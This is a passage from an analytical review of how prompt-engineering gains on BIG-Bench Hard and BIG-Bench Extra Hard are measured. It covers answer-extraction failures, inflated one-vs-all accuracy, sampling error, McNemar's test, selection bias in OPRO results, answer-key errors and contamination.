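With GPT-4o-mini, the few-shot prompt scored 4 points below the zero-shot one, whereas with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it scored higher. The most obvious explanation is that GPT-4o-mini is the stronger model and had less to learn from examples. The examples probably differed too. He et al. used up to three examples with reasoning for each task, whereas Onawole et al. treated few-shot and chain of thought as separate techniques and introduced task-specific examples only in their second phase. Few-shot prompts did poorly in that phase too.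 If the examples showed only answers, they could have discouraged the model from reasoning, as answer-only examples did in Wan et al.'s experiments on sarcasm detection.

These averages cover 27 tasks, so they can't confirm the separate predictions for ordering puzzles and pronouns. Losses on a few other tasks could also hide a gain on logical deduction, which makes up three of the 27.

### How much BBH can still measure

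By early 2025 the leading models scored above 90 per cent on BBH, and reports on new models had largely stopped including it. Google researchers give several reasons in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, including that most questions need only a few steps and some have shortcuts. In the task on geometric shapes, for example, a drawing code with exactly three line commands always describes a triangle, so a model can answer without working out the shape.

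A better prompt can raise an already high score only slightly. A model that answers 95 per cent of 250 questions correctly gets about 12 wrong. An instruction that corrected a quarter of those mistakes would add 1.2 points, but such a score typically varies by 1.4 points through chance. Confirming a gain that small would take roughly ten to twenty such tests. BBH remains useful for comparing prompts on small models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which still gets about a third of the questions wrong without examples.

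In the trials of three optimisers on nine BBH tasks, MIPROv2 scored far higher on the seven-object deduction puzzles than on disambiguation, so the two tasks may not be equally close to the ceiling. Some of the remaining pronoun errors may reflect debatable answers in the key. A prompt can fix such errors only by teaching the model to agree with the key.

### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

The successor, BBEH, replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests similar skills. It has 200 questions per task, except for disambiguation, which has 120. Its questions are on average about six times as long as those in BBH. The designers revised each task until two Gemini reference models, one general and one reasoning, both scored below 70 per cent.

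BoardgameQA replaces the ordering puzzles of logical deduction with questions about board games. Each question gives some facts, rules that can contradict each other, and a list of which rules take priority. The model has to decide whether a statement is proved, disproved or unknown, which takes six to eight steps of inference. To make the task work without examples, the designers explained in the prompt, for instance, that a rule applies only if all its conditions can be proved. Models answer "unknown" too often. GPT-4o did so in 82 per cent of its answers, although "unknown" is correct for only a third of the questions.

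Zebra puzzles, which replace BBH's formal fallacies task, are closer to the old ordering puzzles. The model has to combine many clues to work out who has which property, and the designers added irrelevant clues.

The new disambiguation task keeps the old format but has longer sentences, more pronouns and more answer options. In one of the simpler items, John sees a deer and its fawn in the forest, followed by "It was beautiful." The answer is "ambiguous", because "it" could refer to either animal. Ten of the paper's authors wrote the questions, and another author checked each answer. Even so, 25 of the 120 questions needed changes, which suggests that careful readers find it hard to agree on when a pronoun is clear.

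The table gives accuracy in per cent for four models. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, from OpenAI, are reasoning models.

| Task | Guessing | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA | 33.3 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 75.5 | 53.0 |
| Zebra puzzles | 15.4 | 19.0 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 67.5 |
| Disambiguation | 21.0 | 34.2 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 58.3 |

The better reasoning model's lead over GPT-4o was much larger on deduction than on disambiguation, much as Sprague and colleagues' results predict. On each of the two deduction tasks, the better reasoning model beat GPT-4o by about 35 points. On disambiguation, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly below GPT-4o, and o3-mini scored only 6.6 points above it, a difference of eight questions out of 120 that could be due to luck. DeepSeek-R1 scored below chance on the zebra puzzles, probably because its reasoning ran too long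 and broke down before it gave an answer. These models differ in more than their use of reasoning, so the comparison is rough.

Over all 23 tasks, the best general model answered 23.9 per cent of questions correctly and the best reasoning model answered 54.2 per cent. The paper's headline figures are lower, at 9.8 and 44.8 per cent, because they use the harmonic mean, which falls sharply when a model fails on a few tasks. These scores date from early 2025. Models have improved greatly since, so the scores are more useful for comparing the tasks than for judging current models.

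BBEH is too hard for prompt experiments on many small models. He et al. measured 11.2 per cent accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, below the 13.1 per cent from always giving each task's most common answer. ReSyn training raised the model's accuracy to 14.3 per cent. With scores this low, differences between an instruction and worked examples would mostly be noise, as they were for Llama-2-7b-chat on the longest BBH puzzles.

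## Audits of scoring, selection and sampling error

Two teams' disambiguation scores for text-bison differ by 35 points, which suggests that a measurement flaw could easily create or hide a difference between two prompts. Such flaws come mainly from the program that reads the answers, the number of questions, how researchers choose which prompts to report, and the answer key.

### Scores below the level of guessing

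In the OPRO experiments, text-bison answered 12 of the 200 disambiguation test questions correctly (6.0 per cent) with the prompt "Let's think step by step." Guessing among three options would get about 67 right, with a standard deviation of about 7. The shortfall of 55 questions is too large to be bad luck. Poor reasoning can't explain it either, because a model with no ability to do the task would still score about as well as guessing.

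That leaves unreadable answers as the most likely explanation, though this is an inference. Yang and colleagues show in an appendix where they placed each instruction, but not how their program extracted the answers. The text-bison prompt they print contains only an instruction and a question, and does not request a particular answer format. If the model reasoned as well with the sentence as with the empty prompt, which scored 68.5 per cent, the program must have extracted only about one answer in eleven. Wan and colleagues got a much higher score from the same sentence with answer tags, which supports this explanation.

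A similar failure probably occurred on Web of Lies, a yes-or-no task on which guessing would score 50 per cent. With PaLM 2-L, "Let's solve the problem." got none of the 50 search questions right and 8 of the 200 test questions (4 per cent). A search that started from this sentence found an instruction that scored 58.5 per cent, an apparent gain of 54.5 points, but the empty prompt scored 54.0 per cent.

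Such failures usually favour the optimised instruction. A search rejects any wording that produces unreadable answers, because those answers count as wrong, while a fixed sentence is not corrected in this way. The best disambiguation instruction for text-bison told the model to "select the correct option or state if it is ambiguous", which describes the form of the answer as well as the task. Part of its 7-point lead over the empty prompt may therefore come from more readable answers.

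The empty prompt can fail in the same way. It scored 37.5 per cent with PaLM 2-L on navigation, another yes-or-no task, which is well below chance. It scored far above chance on logical deduction and disambiguation with both models, so a failure that large is unlikely there, though the program may still have missed some answers.

### A corrected score for the same model

He and colleagues found a smaller scoring fault when they measured Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on BBH. An earlier paper had reported 62.7 per cent with three worked examples. Its program searched for fixed phrases such as "So the answer is", and often missed answers that the model phrased slightly differently. He and colleagues made two changes:

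- They told the model to put its answer between tags and showed it an example answer from the task.
- They accepted an answer that stated the chosen option without its letter, such as "Alice" instead of "(A)".

The score rose by 7.7 points to 70.4 per cent, a larger gain than the 4.5 points the model gained from three examples in their own experiments. Because they changed the prompt and the matching rule together, it is unclear how much each contributed. Some of the gain could even come from better answers rather than more accurate matching.

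The old rule may still affect one comparison by He and colleagues. Their trained model scored 75.2 per cent and a rival scored 66.5, but they took the rival's score from the earlier paper, so it may be too low for the same reason.

### A measure that makes weak models look strong

The definition of accuracy can also distort a comparison. Yousefi, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Prompt Perturbation on Reducing Bias and Hallucination*, tested four models on 40 logical deduction questions and reported 76 per cent accuracy for Claude 3 Opus, although the model had answered only 40 per cent of the questions correctly.

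The higher figure comes from a method called one-vs-all, which turns a question with *k* options into *k* separate yes-or-no judgements. A right answer makes all *k* judgements correct. A wrong answer makes two of them incorrect, one for the option the model chose and one for the option it should have chosen. If the model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, its one-vs-all accuracy is

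1 − 2(1 − *a*)/*k*

With *k* = 5, this formula reproduces all four published accuracies, so the puzzles probably had five options. The last row of the table shows the formula's result for guessing.

| Model | Questions answered correctly (%) | One-vs-all accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.5 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4 | 30.0 | 72.0 |
| Guessing | 20.0 | 68.0 |

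One-vs-all accuracy makes weak models look strong and shrinks the differences between them to two fifths of their real size. A reader who compared a one-vs-all score of 76 per cent with an ordinary accuracy from another paper would badly overrate the model.

### How much a score varies by chance

A test set is a sample of the questions that researchers could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If a prompt's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

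√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

About 95 per cent of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. The table shows this margin for a prompt with 57 per cent accuracy, the score of OPRO's best logical deduction instruction with PaLM 2-L.

| Questions | Where a test of this size occurs | Standard error (points) | 95 per cent margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yousefi and colleagues' logical deduction test | 7.8 | ±15.3 |
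| 50 | An OPRO search on one BBH task | 7.0 | ±13.7 |
| 200 | An OPRO test on one BBH task | 3.5 | ±6.9 |
| 600 | Four fifths of all the logical deduction puzzles | 2.0 | ±4.0 |
| 1,319 | The GSM8K test set | 1.4 | ±2.7 |

The difference between two prompts' scores is more uncertain than either score, because both scores vary. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference on 200 questions would be about 5 points. PaLM 2-L's gain of 11.5 points over the empty prompt on logical deduction is 2.3 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in fifty tries. Chance would often produce gaps as large as most of the smaller leads in these studies.

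### Comparing two prompts on the same questions

Researchers usually test both prompts on the same questions, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Only the questions that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong provide evidence about which prompt is better. If the prompts are equally good, each of these questions is as likely to favour one prompt as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

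This test needs more than the two totals. With text-bison on disambiguation, OPRO's instruction answered 146 of 200 questions correctly and the empty prompt answered 137. Many splits would produce that nine-question lead, and the table shows three of them.

| Right only with the optimised instruction | Right only with the empty prompt | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|
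| 12 | 3 | 4% |
| 29 | 20 | 25% |
| 46 | 37 | 38% |

The lead would be fairly good evidence of a real gain if the prompts disagreed on only 15 questions, but weak evidence if they disagreed on 83, roughly the number expected if their errors were unrelated. Yang and colleagues publish only the totals, so a reader can't tell which case applies. Studies that report the split are easier to judge. For example, Giummarra and colleagues found a split of 22 problems to 3 with Qwen, which chance would almost never produce.

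The same reasoning shows how many questions a fair test needs. Suppose a new prompt is truly better by *d*, and the two prompts disagree on a share *q* of the questions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a test needs about

*n* = 7.84 (*q* − *d*²)/*d*²

questions. For a gain of 5 points and disagreement on a fifth of the questions, that is about 620. Disambiguation has only 200 questions left after a search, but a team that pooled the three sizes of logical deduction puzzle could come close. Few of the studies above did so.

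He and colleagues used another paired method, the bootstrap, to compare models on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. It draws a new set of questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and keeps both models' results on each question together. It recalculates the difference between the models, repeats this many times, and checks how consistently one model leads. They required a significance level of 1 per cent. At the 5 per cent level, comparing two equal models on 23 tasks, the number they tested, would produce about one false positive. After training, their model was significantly better than the original on 6 tasks and significantly worse on 1.

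The same method works for two prompts, but it doesn't account for the chance that a search would find a better or worse instruction if it ran again. To measure that variation, researchers have to repeat the search, as Cho and colleagues did.

### Why the winning score is too high

Choosing the instruction with the highest search score favours instructions that scored well by chance. Suppose a search tries 20 instructions that all have a true accuracy of 57 per cent and scores each on a separate set of 50 questions. The standard error of each score is 7 points, and the highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The winner's score would therefore overstate its accuracy by about 13 points.

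In practice, the search scores every instruction on the same 50 questions. If those questions happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, which gives no instruction an advantage. With a correlation of 0.5 between scores, for example, the expected exaggeration falls from 13 points to about 9. Trying more instructions increases it. An OPRO run scores up to 1,600 instructions, and if those scores were independent, the expected exaggeration would be about 24 points. Many of the instructions are near-copies of one another, though, so the actual figure is probably lower.

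OPRO's logical deduction instruction for PaLM 2-L scored 74 per cent on the 50 search questions and 57 per cent on the 200 test questions. Some of this 17-point drop may have occurred because the search questions were slightly easier, since the three prompts that no one had tuned also scored lower on the test questions, by 4 points on average. One of them, "Let's think step by step.", fell from 46 to 37 per cent. If the optimised instruction also lost 4 points for this reason, overfitting accounts for about 13 points of its drop.

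On disambiguation, the correction raises the estimate of overfitting instead of lowering it. The optimised instruction fell from 80 per cent on the search questions to 69 per cent on the test questions, while the untuned prompts scored 5 points higher on the test questions on average. That suggests about 16 points of overfitting, not 11. These corrections are rough because the search scores come from only 50 questions.

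Both instructions still beat the empty prompt on the test despite this overfitting, but only the test score is a fair measure. Yang and colleagues suggest that a larger search set or a shorter search might reduce the gap.

### Choosing by test accuracy

A test score is a fair measure only if the researchers haven't used it to choose the prompt. Yang and colleagues list the GSM8K instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of scoring and proposing models. The published scores for the optimised instructions therefore benefit from the same kind of luck as search scores, though less, because the test has 1,319 questions.

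For PaLM 2-L, the gain from selecting the best instruction is too small to explain the 8.4-point lead of the "deep breath" instruction over "Let's think step by step." At an accuracy of 80 per cent the standard error is 1.1 points, so choosing the best of 20 equally good instructions would add about 2 points at most.

With text-bison, the selection effect could change the conclusion. The four optimised instructions listed scored between 62.7 and 68.5 per cent. Of Yang and colleagues' baselines, APE's sentence scored 65.6 and "Let's think step by step." scored 64.4. The best optimised instruction leads the best baseline by 2.9 points, but choosing the best of 20 could add up to 2.4 points at this accuracy. The instruction that GPT-4 proposed scored lower than both baselines even after this selection.

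Selective reporting is a wider problem. Kearns cites evidence that companies distorted a popular public ranking of chatbots by publishing only some of their models' results. In both cases the published number is the best of several, and readers can't correct for the unpublished ones.

The published tables also contain a few errors. For each BBH task, Yang and colleagues report accuracy on the search questions, on the test questions and on both together, so the third figure must lie between the first two. For text-bison with the empty prompt on a sarcasm task, the figures are 77.1, 84.6 and 73.1. These are inconsistent, and the combined figure should probably be 83.1. The figures for logical deduction and disambiguation are consistent.

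### What a fair rival would receive

OPRO's lead over fixed sentences partly reflects the 50 labelled questions per task that it uses to search for prompts. The published accuracies allow a simple correction, because a person with the same 50 questions could at least try the three untuned prompts ("Let's think step by step.", APE's sentence and the empty prompt) and use whichever scored highest. The table shows OPRO's lead on the test questions, in percentage points, over "Let's think step by step." and over the prompt chosen this way. Where untuned prompts tied for the highest score on the 50 questions, the second comparison uses the average of their test scores.

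| Scorer model | Task | Lead over "Let's think step by step." | Lead over the best untuned prompt on the search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | Average of 23 tasks | 15.0 | 9.5 |
| PaLM 2-L | Logical deduction | 20.0 | 15.8 |
| PaLM 2-L | Disambiguation | 16.5 | 11.5 |
| text-bison | Average of 23 tasks | 10.4 | 4.9 |
| text-bison | Logical deduction | −4.5 | −3.0 |
| text-bison | Disambiguation | 67.0 | 4.5 |

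Three trials per task remove more than a third of OPRO's average lead with PaLM 2-L and about half of it with text-bison. On a task about judging whether arguments are valid, text-bison scored 82.5 per cent with APE's sentence and 53.0 per cent with the optimised instruction. APE's sentence also scored higher on the search questions, by 84 per cent to 70, so choosing the instruction with the higher search score would have selected it.

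The rule still gives the rival far less than the search had. A fair comparison would give each side:

- the same labelled questions, which a person could also read for mistakes before rewriting a prompt;
- the same number of scored trials;
- the same request for an answer format and the same program to read the answers;
- a test set that neither side has used.

It would also let the rival tune every part of its prompt, including the worked examples. Wan and colleagues found that worked examples usually performed better than instructions when both were given the same number of trials.

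Comparisons between models also depend on the prompt. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), from Stanford University and the software company SAP, compared models using a fixed prompt template and using a prompt optimised for each model. Optimisation greatly changed the final ranking, so a single shared prompt is not a neutral basis for comparison.

### Tuning on easy puzzles and testing on hard ones

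Some overfitting doesn't show up on held-out questions from the same set. An instruction for ordering three objects might do well on new three-object puzzles and fail on puzzles with more objects. Fu and colleagues tested for this by tuning prompts on the three-object version of logical deduction and scoring them on the five- and seven-object versions.

They attribute the problem to prompts that accumulate narrow rules. For a prompt *p*, they define

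inefficiency(*p*) = length in tokens × (1 − average scope of its rules)

The scope of a rule is the degree to which it's relevant across the whole range of questions, from 0 to 1. In a counting task, "list each item before counting" has a wide scope, while "count tomatoes as vegetables" has a narrow one. Their method, TextReg, doesn't calculate this quantity. It uses a language model to keep it low in three steps:

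1. It sorts the criticism of each wrong answer into general rules, fixes for a single case and comments on style. It keeps only the general rules, and favours those that have come up before.
2. After each rewrite, it checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20 per cent or its rules have become narrower. If so, it writes a request to shorten or generalise them.
3. It rewrites the prompt again, following the corrections first and the request second.

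In each search, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 36 training questions, and GPT-4o wrote the criticism and the revisions. The team ran every search four times and tested the prompts on four other small models, with 250 questions for each puzzle size. The main baselines were TextGrad, which revises a prompt using a model's criticism, and REVOLVE, which also tracks how the answers change from one step to the next. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four test models.

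| Prompt | Five objects | Seven objects |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned step-by-step prompt | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| TextGrad | 49.8 | 46.1 |
| TextGrad with as many model calls as TextReg | 54.9 | 50.1 |
| REVOLVE | 51.8 | 46.4 |
| OPRO | 53.2 | 46.9 |
| MIPROv2 | 54.9 | 46.9 |
| TextReg | 56.9 | 51.5 |

Fu and colleagues emphasise that TextReg beats TextGrad by about 7 points with five objects and 5 with seven, but it beats the untuned prompt by only about 2 points on each. None of the nine rival results beat the untuned prompt on five objects, and only the longer TextGrad search beat it on seven. The tuned prompts barely improved on new puzzles from the easy three-object version either. With the model used in the search, the untuned prompt scored 91.0 per cent on these and TextGrad's scored 92.2.

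The longer puzzles may not be the main cause of TextGrad's losses. On five-object puzzles, its prompts scored almost the same as the untuned prompt with Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but more than 10 points lower with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct. If the longer puzzles were the problem, all four models should have scored lower. TextGrad had tuned its prompts to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so their wording may have suited some of the other models poorly.

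Prompt length is another possible cause. TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351 over 12 steps, while its average accuracy with two of the models on seven-object versions of logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects fell from 42.0 to 39.8 per cent. TextReg's prompts grew to 160 tokens and reached 47.0 per cent. But REVOLVE's were shorter, at 131 tokens, and scored 43.9. A version of TextGrad with a length penalty also did worse than TextReg, so short prompts alone don't explain the result.

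### Errors in the answer key

Kearns lists human labelling errors among the general faults of benchmarks. How these errors affect a comparison of prompts depends on whether they are random or follow a pattern.

Random errors in the answer key make differences between prompts look smaller. If a share *e* of the key's answers is wrong, and the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options, the gap between two prompts on questions with *k* options shrinks by the factor 1 − *ek*/(*k* − 1). For disambiguation, with three options, a key with 5 per cent errors would shrink a 10-point gap to about 9.3 points. Random errors also limit the best possible score, which matters more for strong models.

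Systematic errors in the answer key can create a difference in scores. If the key regularly marks a certain kind of sentence as ambiguous when most readers would find it clear, a search for instructions can find one that reproduces the error. Because the same people wrote the answers to the held-out questions, that instruction would also score higher on them, and splitting the questions into search and test sets cannot reveal the problem.

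The answer key for logical deduction is much easier to check than the one for disambiguation. For an ordering puzzle, a program can list every possible order, remove those that break a clue, and check which option is true in the orders that remain, all in a fraction of a second even with seven objects. Checking a pronoun question would require several people to judge each sentence independently, and they might not agree. Differences between prompts on disambiguation are therefore harder to interpret, even when the scoring program works and the test is large enough.

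### Questions the model may have seen

A benchmark's questions can also end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Kearns notes that models can reach unrealistic scores by memorising the questions. BBH has been public since 2022, which is a reason to suspect contamination in later models but doesn't show that it occurred.

Contamination could hide real differences between prompts, because a model that has memorized an answer may give it under any prompt. It could also favor the standard worked examples. These have circulated together with the questions, so a prompt that includes them resembles the published benchmark and might trigger recall more reliably.

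Rewording the questions is one way to look for memorised answers, since a model that had memorised the originals should score lower on the new versions. Yousefi and colleagues had GPT-4 write reworded versions of their 40 logical deduction questions, giving 120 in all. Scores fell from 37.5 to 30.2 per cent for GPT-3.5 and from 32.5 to 26.0 per cent for GPT-4o, but neither change was statistically significant. Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 40.0 to 82.3 per cent, the opposite of the effect expected from memorisation.

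A gain that large from rewording is suspicious. GPT-4 may have made the puzzles easier or changed their meaning, or the new wording may have led the model to reason before answering, while the original prompts asked only for answers. The reworded questions also came from just 40 puzzles, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate puzzles would.

New questions are a cleaner test. Programs like those He and colleagues used to make training puzzles would generate enough new ordering puzzles, with reliable answers, to detect a 5-point difference between prompts and rule out memorised answers. People still have to write and label pronoun questions.
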